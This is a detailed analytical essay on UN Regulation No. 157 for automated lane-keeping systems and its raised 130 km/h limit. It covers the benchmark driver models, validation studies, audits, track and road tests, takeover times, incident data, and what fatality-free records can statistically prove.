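The general standard in the United Nations text requires the system to avoid foreseeable, preventable collisions and to pose no more overall risk than a car driven competently and carefully. A careful driver is sober, awake and watching the road, so this standard is stricter than one based on the average driver.

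The text doesn't apply that standard throughout. Annex 4, which governs the safety audit, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, without specifying that they be driven "competently and carefully". Crash statistics for manually driven vehicles include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could match those statistics while driving worse than a careful person. An authority could still object by citing the stricter definition in the same annex. The manufacturer must make the comparison for each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall, so it can't offset extra crashes in lane changes with fewer rear-end collisions.

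Regulation No. 157 sets no maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes four options for a regulator: set an overall safety target, set a target across a fixed set of scenarios, list the situations in which a system must avoid a crash, or prescribe how the system drives. The regulation relies mainly on listing situations. An authority can check such a list fairly easily, but a pass is weak evidence of how many crashes the system will prevent.

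Annex 3 provides two computer models of a competent and careful driver for deciding which crashes count as preventable. Engineers simulate the modelled driver in a dangerous situation. If the modelled driver avoids the crash, an automated system should avoid it too; otherwise, the crash counts as unpreventable. More crashes therefore count as unpreventable if the modelled driver is slow or clumsy. The annex offers the models as guidance and applies them to three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle (a "cut-out"), or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

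### Model 1: a driver who reacts

Model 1 comes from Japan and was the only driver model in the original regulation. When another vehicle cuts in, it works as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other vehicle while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, since drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once the vehicle goes beyond that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
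3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

When the automated car is doing 130 km/h and a lorry in the next lane is doing 80, the gap closes by 16 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by another 17 before the speeds match. If the lorry is less than about 33 metres ahead when it leaves its normal position, the modelled driver hits it and the crash counts as unpreventable.

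In a cut-out, where the vehicle in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle, the model assumes that the driver was following two seconds behind. At 60 km/h the driver needs about 42 metres to stop and is 33 metres behind the vehicle in front. The driver can stop in time if the obstacle is at least 9 metres beyond that vehicle's rear bumper, so practically every cut-out is preventable. At 130 km/h the driver needs about 138 metres and is 72 metres behind, so the obstacle must be at least 66 metres beyond the bumper. If an automated car kept a one-second gap, which some national rules may allow, and braked in the same way, the obstacle would have to be at least 102 metres beyond the bumper.

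Annex 3's data sheets of model 1's results only go up to 60 km/h. The amended regulation contains charts for speeds up to 130 km/h, but they are in an appendix to Annex 5 that helps authorities choose track tests.

### Model 2: a driver who anticipates

The 2022 amendment added model 2, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had proposed. It represents a driver who notices trouble developing and eases off early, instead of waiting for an emergency. For a cut-in, the calculation has these steps:

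1. The model compares the time the other vehicle needs to drift into the car's path with the time the car needs to get past it. If the car would be clear at least a tenth of a second earlier, the driver does nothing.
2. Otherwise the model gives the gap two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score (PFS) rises as the gap becomes too short to stop in if the other vehicle braked hard. The critical score (CFS) rises as a collision approaches even if the other vehicle keeps its speed.
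3. The driver brakes in proportion to the scores, after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

The braking in m/s² is

braking = 4 × PFS, if CFS = 0

braking = 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS > 0

With the same car and lorry as before, the proactive score rises above zero when the gap falls below about 159 metres. The model sets braking at a gentle 2 m/s² at 130 metres and 4 m/s² at about 102 metres. If the car has not yet begun to slow, the critical score determines the braking from about 35 metres, and braking reaches the model's maximum of 6 m/s² at about 27 metres.

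The first step triggers easily when the car is still far behind the lorry. At a gap of 130 metres, the car needs more than ten seconds to pass. If the lorry is 1.6 metres to the side, a drift of only 15 centimetres per second would bring the lorry into the car's path in that time, so the modelled driver starts to slow down. Drivers wandering within their lane may well drift that fast for a moment.

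The two models can give different results for the same event. If a lorry is 30 metres ahead when it leaves its normal position, and drifts sideways at 0.8 metres per second, the driver in model 1 brakes too late and hits it while going about 23 km/h faster than it. The driver in model 2 reacts as soon as the drift begins, brakes nearly 0.9 seconds earlier and avoids the lorry. An automated system's crash here would be excusable under model 1 but not under model 2, and the regulation doesn't specify which model to use.

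### How the models compare with real drivers

Mattas and colleagues, who developed model 2, compared the models in simulations at up to 130 km/h and then on drone recordings of real traffic on German motorways near Cologne. From the recordings, they picked out the 99 most severe cut-ins. The human driver had avoided a crash in all of them, so a good benchmark should classify every one as preventable. Model 2 did so, but model 1 wrongly classified 9 as unpreventable, and the regulation's separate formula for cut-ins wrongly classified 14 that way. In the cases that model 1 or the formula got wrong, the real drivers had slowed down early and never braked harder than 3 m/s².

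The researchers tested whether the models also brake without cause, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that had stayed in neighbouring lanes. Model 1 braked in 3 of these cases and model 2 in 15,782, or about 6 per cent. Most of that braking was mild. The real drivers slowed at some point in 190,063 of the cases, though often for other reasons.

These numbers don't apply exactly to the regulation. The study set model 2's comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² that WP.29 adopted, which makes the modelled driver start slowing at longer distances. The study also describes model 1 as waiting for an extra 0.72 metres of sideways movement, where the regulation specifies 0.4 seconds. If a vehicle drifts more slowly than 1.8 metres per second, the study's version of model 1 reacts later than the regulation's, which may account for some of its nine errors. The recordings also contain no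 crashes, so they can't show where even a careful driver would fail.

Researchers with no stake in either model later tested both on more dangerous events. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. In each event, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed the events without the volunteer's braking and tested how each model would respond instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

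| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 at most |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds to react however urgent the situation is, whereas people react faster to a more obvious threat. Model 2 sometimes braked too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

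Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that model 2 may be too careful. The case against model 1 is stronger. It crashed where the volunteers in the sample didn't, though two-thirds of them were under 35 and there is no reason to think they were unusually good drivers. The sample is a less fair test of model 2, because the original study found its events mainly by looking for hard braking or swerving. The sample was therefore unlikely to include drivers who noticed the problem early and slowed gently, the kind of driver model 2 is meant to represent.

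A benchmark driver model can also be too careful. It may avoid a crash only because it braked for a meaningless wobble a few seconds earlier, so a crash that no human would have prevented is labelled preventable. This makes approval harder than intended, and a manufacturer that copied the model's behaviour could annoy its customers and surprise the drivers behind them. Excusing crashes that ordinary people avoid would be worse, however. An authority could reasonably treat any crash that model 1 avoids as a failure, and demand an explanation for any crash that only model 2 avoids.

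Researchers have begun to use model 2 for other purposes. In the Nashville tests of assisted lane changes, Mattas and colleagues used it to grade how much difficulty each manoeuvre caused the driver behind. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it with the regulation's values and reports that the critical score jumps from 0 to 1 if the car would be slower than the other vehicle by the end of the reaction time. In that situation the model no longer responds in proportion to the risk.

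### How a simplified scenario can hide a crash

A simulation also needs a description of what the other vehicles do. The regulation describes a cut-in with a few numbers, such as the initial speeds, the gap and the sideways speed. Engineers can then vary each number and generate thousands of tests, which they couldn't do with raw recordings. But the description leaves out some of what drivers do. If a real driver cut in and then braked, a version that assumes constant speed omits the braking and may not reproduce the crash.

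In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) of the Dutch research institute TNO measured how much this matters. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of the vehicle ahead braking from the same German drone recordings. They ran each one ten times, shortening the initial gap from 2 seconds to 0.2, because the original gaps would have produced no crashes to compare. Then they replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones and checked whether the same runs still failed.

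The table gives the number of collisions with the recorded movements, before any simplification.

| | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Leader brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in formula | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Model 2 | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The counts don't measure how often such crashes happen on the road, since hardly anyone follows at a gap of 0.2 seconds. The numbers in the last column are large because the researchers' versions of the formula and of model 1 don't respond to the leader's braking until a collision is close. The regulation's own version of model 1 assumes a two-second gap when the leader brakes, and with that gap it classifies every case as preventable.

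Simplifying the recorded movements changed the results by amounts that varied with the model and the situation. When the vehicle ahead braked, a description like the regulation's, with a starting speed, a final speed and an average deceleration, performed poorly and missed many collisions that occurred with the recorded movements. A statistical method that compressed each recording into five numbers did best on every measure. For cut-ins, letting the other vehicle speed up or slow down gave more accurate results than holding its speed constant. Assuming an instant lane change usually made the results much less accurate because it created dangers that were not in the recording.

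De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that a future amendment require manufacturers to justify their choice of scenario description. This would take little extra work, because a manufacturer that simulates thousands of cut-ins could replay some recordings as a check.

The result also depends on when the scenario starts. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) notes that the regulation's scenarios begin with the lane change, and describes an alternative that begins five seconds before the vehicle moves sideways. The earlier start makes little difference for model 1, but model 2 can't anticipate a danger that is already present when the simulation starts. Mattas and colleagues extended their own simulations backwards in time for this reason.

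### The safety audit

Simulations and tests cannot cover every condition, so the regulation relies on a safety audit for the rest. The manufacturer must explain what the system does, how its parts fit together, what could go wrong and how the design limits the harm. It submits a short information document and a formal package, which the authority keeps for at least ten years after production ends. The most detailed analyses, which may contain trade secrets, stay with the manufacturer, and the authority inspects them there.

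The manufacturer must trace possible dangers back to their causes in the design, and trace each component's failure forward to its effects. If a camera stops working, for example, the analysis should establish whether the car can still detect a motorcycle beside it, how soon it detects the fault and what it does next. The manufacturer also declares the results it expects from its own validation tests and provides evidence that it has met them. The regulation lets the manufacturer set these figures, and the authority checks whether the validation plan is robust enough.

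The audit covers the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must have working procedures for design, for testing, and for tracking and correcting failures, and must arrange regular independent audits of those procedures. Its suppliers need similar arrangements.

The authority assesses this work through "spot checks of selected hazards" rather than repeating it. These checks should establish that the manufacturer's argument is understandable and logical and that the system contains the protections described. The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system and observe the reaction, but it must not test several simultaneous failures. The assessors must know the main standards for automotive safety, including the one on systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation.

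A spot check is a reasonable test of whether a company has documented its work honestly and used sound methods, because a manufacturer that can't predict which hazards the authority will pick has to prepare all of them. But most of the evidence the authority sees comes from the manufacturer, and even many checks on individual hazards can miss an error that affects the whole analysis, such as an optimistic assumption about road grip. The regulation leaves responsibility for safety with the manufacturer even after the authority has accepted the remaining risk.

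### Tests on the track and on the road

On the track, the car must at least:

- keep its lane in bends and when another vehicle drives close beside it
- stop for a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, and for a blocked lane
- follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more
- respond to vehicles that cut in at different speeds and distances
- stop for an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves away
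- drive over a harmless object, such as a manhole lid, without emergency braking

The authority chooses the speeds, distances and positions so that a manufacturer can't tune the system to a published test, a known problem in other kinds of vehicle testing. Some tests must be difficult, which in the guidance for model 1 means that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the crash. The authority must also include some unavoidable collisions, though the manufacturer may be allowed to cover these with documents. For these collisions, the authority checks whether the system keeps trying to reduce the harm or does something unreasonable, such as switching itself off.

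The track tests don't cover every hazard at the higher speeds. A test with a pedestrian crossing the lane is compulsory only up to 60 km/h. Above that, the authority decides whether to assess the situation at all, and it may accept a simulation or a document. The same applies to wrong-way drivers. In the compulsory tests, the car's tyres are at the recommended pressure and the surface must have enough grip for the expected result, so they provide little evidence of how the car performs with worn tyres on a wet road. The manufacturer has to cover those conditions in the audit.

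Simulation can fill some of these gaps, because it can reproduce situations that are too dangerous to stage. The manufacturer must show that the simulation software suits the situation and that its results match those of physical tests. The authority may check this by comparing simulations with its own measurements from the track or the road. Simulation cannot replace any of the required physical tests.

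Once the car has passed on the track, it is tested on public roads among drivers who don't know about the test. For a motorway-speed system, the authority aims for at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic. The authority can also end the test after 16 hours in total if all the compulsory situations have occurred. These include following a lorry, dealing with merging traffic and obeying changes in the speed limit. At the maximum speeds for these conditions, the car would cover less than 1,600 kilometres in 15 hours.

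The authority should try to include roadworks, tunnels, toll stations, closed lanes and approaching emergency vehicles in its tests, but these are only "recommended". If they don't occur, the manufacturer can provide results from its own tests. This is understandable, since the authority can't count on meeting an emergency vehicle during a test, but a car may be approved without the authority ever seeing it encounter one.

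### Whether ten seconds is enough for the driver

A Level 3 system also depends on the driver, who may have been watching a film, to take over when asked. When WP.29 raised the speed limit, it kept the minimum time for responding to this transition demand at ten seconds, but the paragraph that sets the minimum gives no reason for it.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a takeover experiment in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participant did a memory task. When the car was seven seconds (about 194 metres) from a crash blocking the road ahead, it asked the participant to take over. Each participant completed nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with their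 own performance.

Findings from a set-up like this are hard to transfer to an ALKS. The participants had three seconds less than the regulation allows, and they had to deal with the blocked road themselves, whereas an ALKS must stop for such an obstacle without help. Other conditions made their task easier. They were driving 30 km/h below the 130 km/h limit, knew that a request was coming and had been away from the driving task for a minute at most. A customer may have been reading for an hour and may never have received an unexpected request before. A fixed simulator also removes the physical danger, which could make people either calmer or less careful than on a motorway.

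*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes the time a driver takes to respond from the time the situation allows. It proposes a relationship between these two times and the quality of the takeover, and recommends testing it in new experiments with warning times ranging from very short to excessively long. The experiments would assess takeovers using both measurements, such as reaction time and how close the car came to a collision, and the driver's own account of workload and comfort. If the relationship still needs testing, there is not yet a firm basis for calling any single number of seconds sufficient.

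A driver also needs time after taking control before the driving settles down. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* concerns this stabilisation time, for which Regulation No. 157 has no requirement. A driver who takes the wheel and looks at the road three seconds into a ten-second transition demand ends it and gives up the remaining seven seconds, in which the car would have covered another 250 metres at 130 km/h. That driver may not yet know what is in the next lane.

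Whether ten seconds is enough time for a driver to take over depends on what happens if the driver is too slow. The system then makes a minimum risk manoeuvre, and if this fallback works, the result is usually an unnecessary stop. Ten seconds is therefore defensible as a minimum wait before the manoeuvre, and a manufacturer may set a longer one. Ten seconds is much less reassuring when a driver takes over in a hurry, because the system then switches off and no longer protects against a bad decision. A severe failure is worse still, because the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements and the driver might be needed within a second or two.

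The regulation requires enough time for "a safe transition to manual driving", and an authority could ask for a trial with ordinary drivers at 130 km/h before accepting that a system meets this requirement. But the regulation mentions tests with real users only as one example of suitable validation, so a manufacturer could receive approval without measuring how its customers drive in the first half-minute after a takeover.

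### Rare events and hazards that nobody listed

The checks before approval are a good way to establish whether a system can perform specific tasks. If a car travelling at 130 km/h on a test track brakes for a motorcycle, and does so again at other distances and positions, the authority has solid evidence that the sensors, software and brakes work together in that situation. The authority can repeat the test after a software update. A few drives can also expose common faults, such as braking for shadows or drifting towards a lorry in the next lane.

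These tests can't measure how often a rare failure occurs. Mattas and colleagues cite a figure of one fatal crash for every 3.4 million hours of human driving. A standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that a system crashes less than once in a third of the time it has driven without a crash. After 16 hours on the road without a crash, that limit is about once every 5 hours. To establish that fatal crashes are no more frequent than in human driving, the system would need about 10 million hours without one. A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than eleven years to reach that total, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

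Concentrating on difficult situations makes sense because an hour of staged emergencies can reveal more than months of ordinary driving. But the authority still can't calculate a rate from the results without knowing how often each emergency occurs, and ordinary traffic data may contain too few emergencies to estimate that. For example, *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) searched German drone recordings for situations relevant to the original 60 km/h system and found 38 cases of a braking vehicle ahead. The hardest braking was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation's track test uses at least 6 m/s². The test is rightly harsher than everyday traffic, but the recordings don't show how many times a year a customer will face braking that hard.

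A hazard that nobody has listed is harder to deal with than one that is listed but rare. The driver models cover three situations, all involving vehicles travelling in the same direction. The manufacturer's engineers have to think of other hazards themselves, such as a mattress falling from a trailer, smoke drifting across the road or a driver who has learned to fool the attention monitor. The authority may add scenarios, and assessors who have examined several manufacturers' systems will know of dangers that one company has missed. But if neither side thinks of a hazard, neither will document it or test for it, and the first evidence of it will come from a customer's car.

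## Evidence from cars in use

If the manufacturer's engineers and the approval authority both miss a hazard, someone has to notice it in customers' cars and tell the people who can act on it. Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder in every car and requires manufacturers to monitor and report incidents. Data from both sources, gathered while the limit was 60 km/h, could have informed decisions about higher speeds, but its usefulness depended on what the recorder stored, who saw the data and how far the cars drove.

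### What the car records

Under the amended United Nations text, the recorder, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), makes an entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre, has a severe failure or detects a collision. Where relevant, the entry includes a reason. The reason for a transition demand may be a system failure, a driver who has unbuckled the belt or no longer seems available, or a planned event such as a motorway exit. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second.

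The required entries are enough to reconstruct a handover. If the system issued a demand at 08:14:05 and the driver overrode the steering at 08:14:11, the driver took six seconds, give or take a second or two. The intervals between switching the system on and off also add up to the total hours of automated driving. But the required entries don't include speed, place or distance, so an analyst can calculate failures per hour but not per kilometre, and can't tell an hour at 10 km/h from an hour at 60 km/h.

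The log also omits anything the system does not detect. If the sensors miss a pedestrian and the car happens to pass safely, the log has no entry. If the driver looks up and brakes just in time, the log records the braking but not the reason for it.

These limits matter less when someone investigates an individual crash. The data must survive a severe impact, and an investigator can read them through the car's diagnostic port, along with data from the separate event data recorder, which covers the moments around a crash. Once the log's memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The text sets no minimum capacity, although according to a footnote GRVA was considering 2,500 timestamps, to match six months of use. At that capacity, anyone who wanted a car's full history would have to copy the log about twice a year.

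### Who receives the information

The regulation makes the log available "subject to requirements of national and regional law" but doesn't specify who may read it. If the law requires it, data retrieved after a crash must omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the car or its owner. The timing of each entry is then given only as the number of seconds between it and the crash. Researchers could still use this data to study takeovers.

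Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents and crashes "caused by" the system while it is engaged, and report critical ones to the approval authorities. The text gives collisions with other road users and potential safety gaps as examples of what to report, but sets no deadline. The manufacturer must also judge whether the system caused an incident before deciding whether it counts. Suppose an ALKS brakes hard for a shadow and a lorry runs into the back of the car. The police may well blame the lorry driver, but an engineer looking for faults would want that crash reported.

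The clause doesn't require manufacturers to report how far the cars have driven, either. Without the distance, readers can't tell whether five collisions happened over a million kilometres, which would be alarming, or over a billion, which would be reassuring. An authority can ask for the distance, but other countries may never see the answer.

The regulation does not require manufacturers or authorities to publish any of this, so a public safety record for ALKS would exist only if one of them released it voluntarily. The heise article *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* discusses price and demand in explaining why Mercedes-Benz dropped its system from its flagship saloon, but gives no crash count or distance driven.

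### The cars that reached customers

Few Level 3 cars have been on sale. Honda was first, leasing 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system to customers in Japan under a national approval.

| System | Market | Available from | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan | March 2021 | 50 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany | 2022 | 60 km/h |
| Drive Pilot, American version | California and Nevada | late 2023 | 64 km/h (40 mph) |
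| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | March 2024 | 60 km/h |
| Drive Pilot, updated version | Germany | early 2025 | 95 km/h |

Only the German entries in the table fall under Regulation No. 157. Sales figures for them are hard to find, but heise reports that few customers were willing to pay several thousand euros extra for Drive Pilot, even among S-Class buyers.

Drivers who paid for the system could seldom use it at first. The day after news of the first approval, the system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin wondered on a mailing list how a 60 km/h system could cover many motorways. He writes in *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving* (Ladkin, 2021) that the only 60 km/h limits on the Autobahn are in narrow lanes past roadworks. The system's main use was in traffic jams, where cars move slowly whatever the limit, so an owner who avoided the rush hour might have gone weeks without turning it on.

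Germany's vehicle authority approved the 95 km/h version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2024. TÜV Rheinland, which carried out the tests as the technical service, calls this an extended type approval in *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). In *Approved* (2024), Mercedes-Benz promised a free update to owners whose cars already had Drive Pilot.

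Mercedes-Benz raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h, using only half of the 70 km/h that the amendment had added. According to aeemobility's *Mercedes-Benz*, the faster system worked in the right-hand lane while following another vehicle, which kept an important feature of driving in a jam. The company therefore widened its operational design domain more cautiously than WP.29 had widened the limits for approval. Indian Autos Blog's *Germany Approves Mercedes-Benz for 95 km/h Level 3 Self-Driving* reports that the company was aiming for 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

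### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW stopped

About a year after the 95 km/h version went on sale, Mercedes-Benz temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, as Dnistran reported on 14 January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The revised S-Class came without it. According to heise, Mercedes-Benz says Levels 3 and 4 will return but hasn't said when, and this generation of the S-Class will almost certainly not get them.

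The reasons were mainly commercial. According to heise, the system did not attract customers because it had a top speed of 95 km/h, came with many restrictions and required drivers to be ready to take over within seconds. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that drivers in the United States had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a system that worked only in clear daylight on certain highways. WardsAuto also mentions that a Level 3 system is difficult to certify state by state.

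BMW made a similar decision. Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* reports that both companies cited regulatory challenges and a lack of demand. It also notes the cost of lidar, the laser sensors these systems use.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both turned to supervised Level 2 systems. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW motorway assistant that allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the price of the "former" Personal Pilot L3. In November 2026 Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can assist the driver along a whole route, including at city junctions. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the approval is under UN Regulation No. 171 and that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were to receive the system from December.

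Buyers who want automation at 130 km/h can have it now if they watch the road. They give up the main benefit of an ALKS, but they also avoid much of its cost, and the car never has to issue a transition demand to a driver who has been watching a film. Manufacturers acted on clear evidence about buyer demand from the years when these systems ran at up to 60 and then 95 km/h.

### Whether any car has approval for 130 km/h

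The highest speed for which a manufacturer has announced approval under Regulation No. 157 appears to be 95 km/h. In December 2024, Mercedes-Benz called its system the fastest certified Level 3 system in a standard production car. Two years later, Matta still compared faster tests in China with the 95 km/h figure in *BYD gegen Mercedes*. A carmaker could have an unannounced approval for 130 km/h, but it would have good reason to advertise it.

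The Chinese tests go up to 120 km/h, the speed limit on Chinese motorways. BYD announced its test permit on 2 December 2026, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that several vehicles were already on the road. The permit covers only BYD's own test cars. Matta notes that the company hasn't said which authority issued it, or which stretches of motorway and how many cars it covers. A BYD manager has suggested that customers might get Level 3 from about 2028. Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has also obtained a Level 3 test permit, in Hefei, and hopes to deliver cars in 2027.

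BYD's tests can at least produce evidence at a given speed before customers use the system at that speed. In Europe, almost four years after the 130 km/h limit took effect, no customer seems to have used an approved system above 95 km/h.

### What a record without deaths can prove

If the Level 3 cars in Germany have never caused a death, what we can conclude from that depends on how far they have driven.

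If a system causes deaths at an average rate of r per kilometre, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

After a million kilometres without a death, the death rate could still be as high as three per million kilometres. The safety calculation for 16 hours of road tests used the same rule, with time in place of distance.

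Deaths on German motorways are rare, at roughly 1.5 per billion vehicle-kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an ALKS does no worse, cars using it would have to drive about 2 billion kilometres (3 divided by the death rate) without causing a death.

The cars have almost certainly driven much less than that. A generous assumption is that 5,000 of them each drove 1,000 kilometres a year with the system on, or 40 hours in traffic jams at an average of 25 km/h. Over four years they would have covered 20 million kilometres, which puts the upper bound on the death rate at 150 per billion kilometres, a hundred times the human rate. At that pace, reaching 2 billion kilometres would take 400 years, or 40 years with a fleet ten times as large.

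Even 2 billion kilometres might be too few to show that the system is as safe as human drivers. The human death rate includes high-speed crashes, while the ALKS would have driven in slow traffic, where deaths are rare. A fair comparison would use the death rate for human drivers in traffic jams. That rate is presumably lower, so showing that the ALKS matches it would take even more driving.

American calculations give distances of the same order. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) adds a safety factor of two, and its worked example requires about 844 million miles (1.4 billion kilometres) without a failure.

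Good evidence gathered before road driving can reduce the distance cars must drive to show they are safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of showing that automated cars match the average American driver. The classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles, while one that takes account of earlier evidence requires 69 million. The lower figure applies only if an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, and few people could honestly claim that confidence in a new system. The distances grow once deaths occur, as they eventually will in any large fleet. Showing that a system is 20 per cent safer than human drivers could take about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths.

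### Building confidence from safe driving

No manufacturer can drive billions of kilometres before selling its first car. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore proposes a more modest goal than proving a very low accident rate. An assessor works out how likely the fleet is to complete a limited amount of further driving without the automation causing an accident. Safe driving by a small fleet can then justify a larger one, and that fleet's record may justify a still larger one.

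The assessor starts with P, the confidence before any driving that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have such a fault, it had some chance x of getting through the past driving without an accident anyway. The chance of driving k times as far again without one is then

confidence = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so the method assumes the value that gives the lowest confidence. If P is 90 per cent and k is 5, that value is about 0.69, which represents a fault rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause trouble later. Confidence in five times as much safe driving is then 94 per cent.

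The result depends heavily on P, the assessor's initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues write that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet can safely drive as far again as it already has, the assessor must start with a P of 82 per cent. The required P rises to 92 per cent for five times the distance and to almost 95 per cent for a hundred times.

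With k at 5, a year of safe driving by a fleet of constant size justifies five more years. If the manufacturer instead adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, because there are more cars and each has been driving for longer. The total then reaches six times the first year's distance after √6, or about 2.45, years, so the first year of safe driving justifies only about 1.45 more years.

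A sudden increase in production shortens this period further. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles operate safely for two years and the manufacturer then adds ten a month. The period of justified confidence falls to ten months before it recovers. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below about 15 months.

This is a sound way to widen a permission in steps, but each step only increases the number of vehicles. The method assumes that the vehicle stays the same and that future driving presents the same mix of conditions as past driving. Bishop and colleagues include the position and speed of vehicles among those conditions, and they warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter. Under these assumptions, a good record at 60 km/h could justify selling more cars limited to 60 km/h, but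 not letting them drive at 130 km/h.

Even selling more of the same cars would make the assumptions harder to justify. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a complicated consumer car has no dangerous faults. For such cars they accept a very low failure rate instead, but only during early testing. In their example, one test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. If these 13 car-months pass without an accident, there is 90 per cent confidence that the nine cars can drive for about another four months without one.

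A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up, and a software update can undermine it too. In June 2025, for example, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) began a campaign in which dealers updated the Drive Pilot software in American cars. To count driving from before an update, an assessor needs good reason to think the update did not make the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using an earlier record after a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement.

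### From the traffic jam to the open motorway

A safety record from one setting can still count as evidence in another if there is reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) works out how much weight the record can be given. Engineers apply this reasoning in stress tests, where a control system that has coped with an unusually high share of difficult situations should do at least as well in ordinary use.

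Raising a speed limit moves in the opposite direction, from the easier setting to the harder one. A good record at 130 km/h would say a lot about driving at 60, but the reverse is not true. A formula that Salako and colleagues use for stress tests helps to explain why:

overall failure rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × the chance of failing in it)

Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h changes how often many situations occur and how hard they are to handle. Vehicles in a jam often squeeze into short gaps, so a system driving slowly may encounter close cut-ins more often than one driving fast. Both have to brake for slower lorries, but this is harder at 130 km/h.

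A car in a traffic jam never encounters a tyre lying 140 metres ahead on an empty motorway, so this situation adds nothing to the failure rate in jams, however badly the system would handle it. Suppose that on the open motorway such objects appear once every 100,000 kilometres and that the system would fail to stop for half of them. The cars could drive 20 million kilometres in traffic jams without revealing the fault, but over the same distance at 130 km/h they would encounter 200 such objects and hit 100. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of driving the cars have done.

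Mercedes-Benz's 95 km/h version works only while the car follows another vehicle in the right-hand lane. This makes more of the old record relevant, because the car seldom has to be the first to spot a distant obstacle. Stopping distances are still longer and traffic in the next lane is faster, but the car meets fewer unfamiliar situations than it would if the limit rose straight to 130 km/h on an open road. A regulator that wanted to rely on experience could likewise have begun by allowing higher speeds only behind another vehicle.

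### What the 60 km/h stage could have taught

Experience in traffic jams is much more useful for studying problems that occur at any speed, such as drivers ignoring transition demands and sensors failing. These problems are also common enough to count, unlike deaths.

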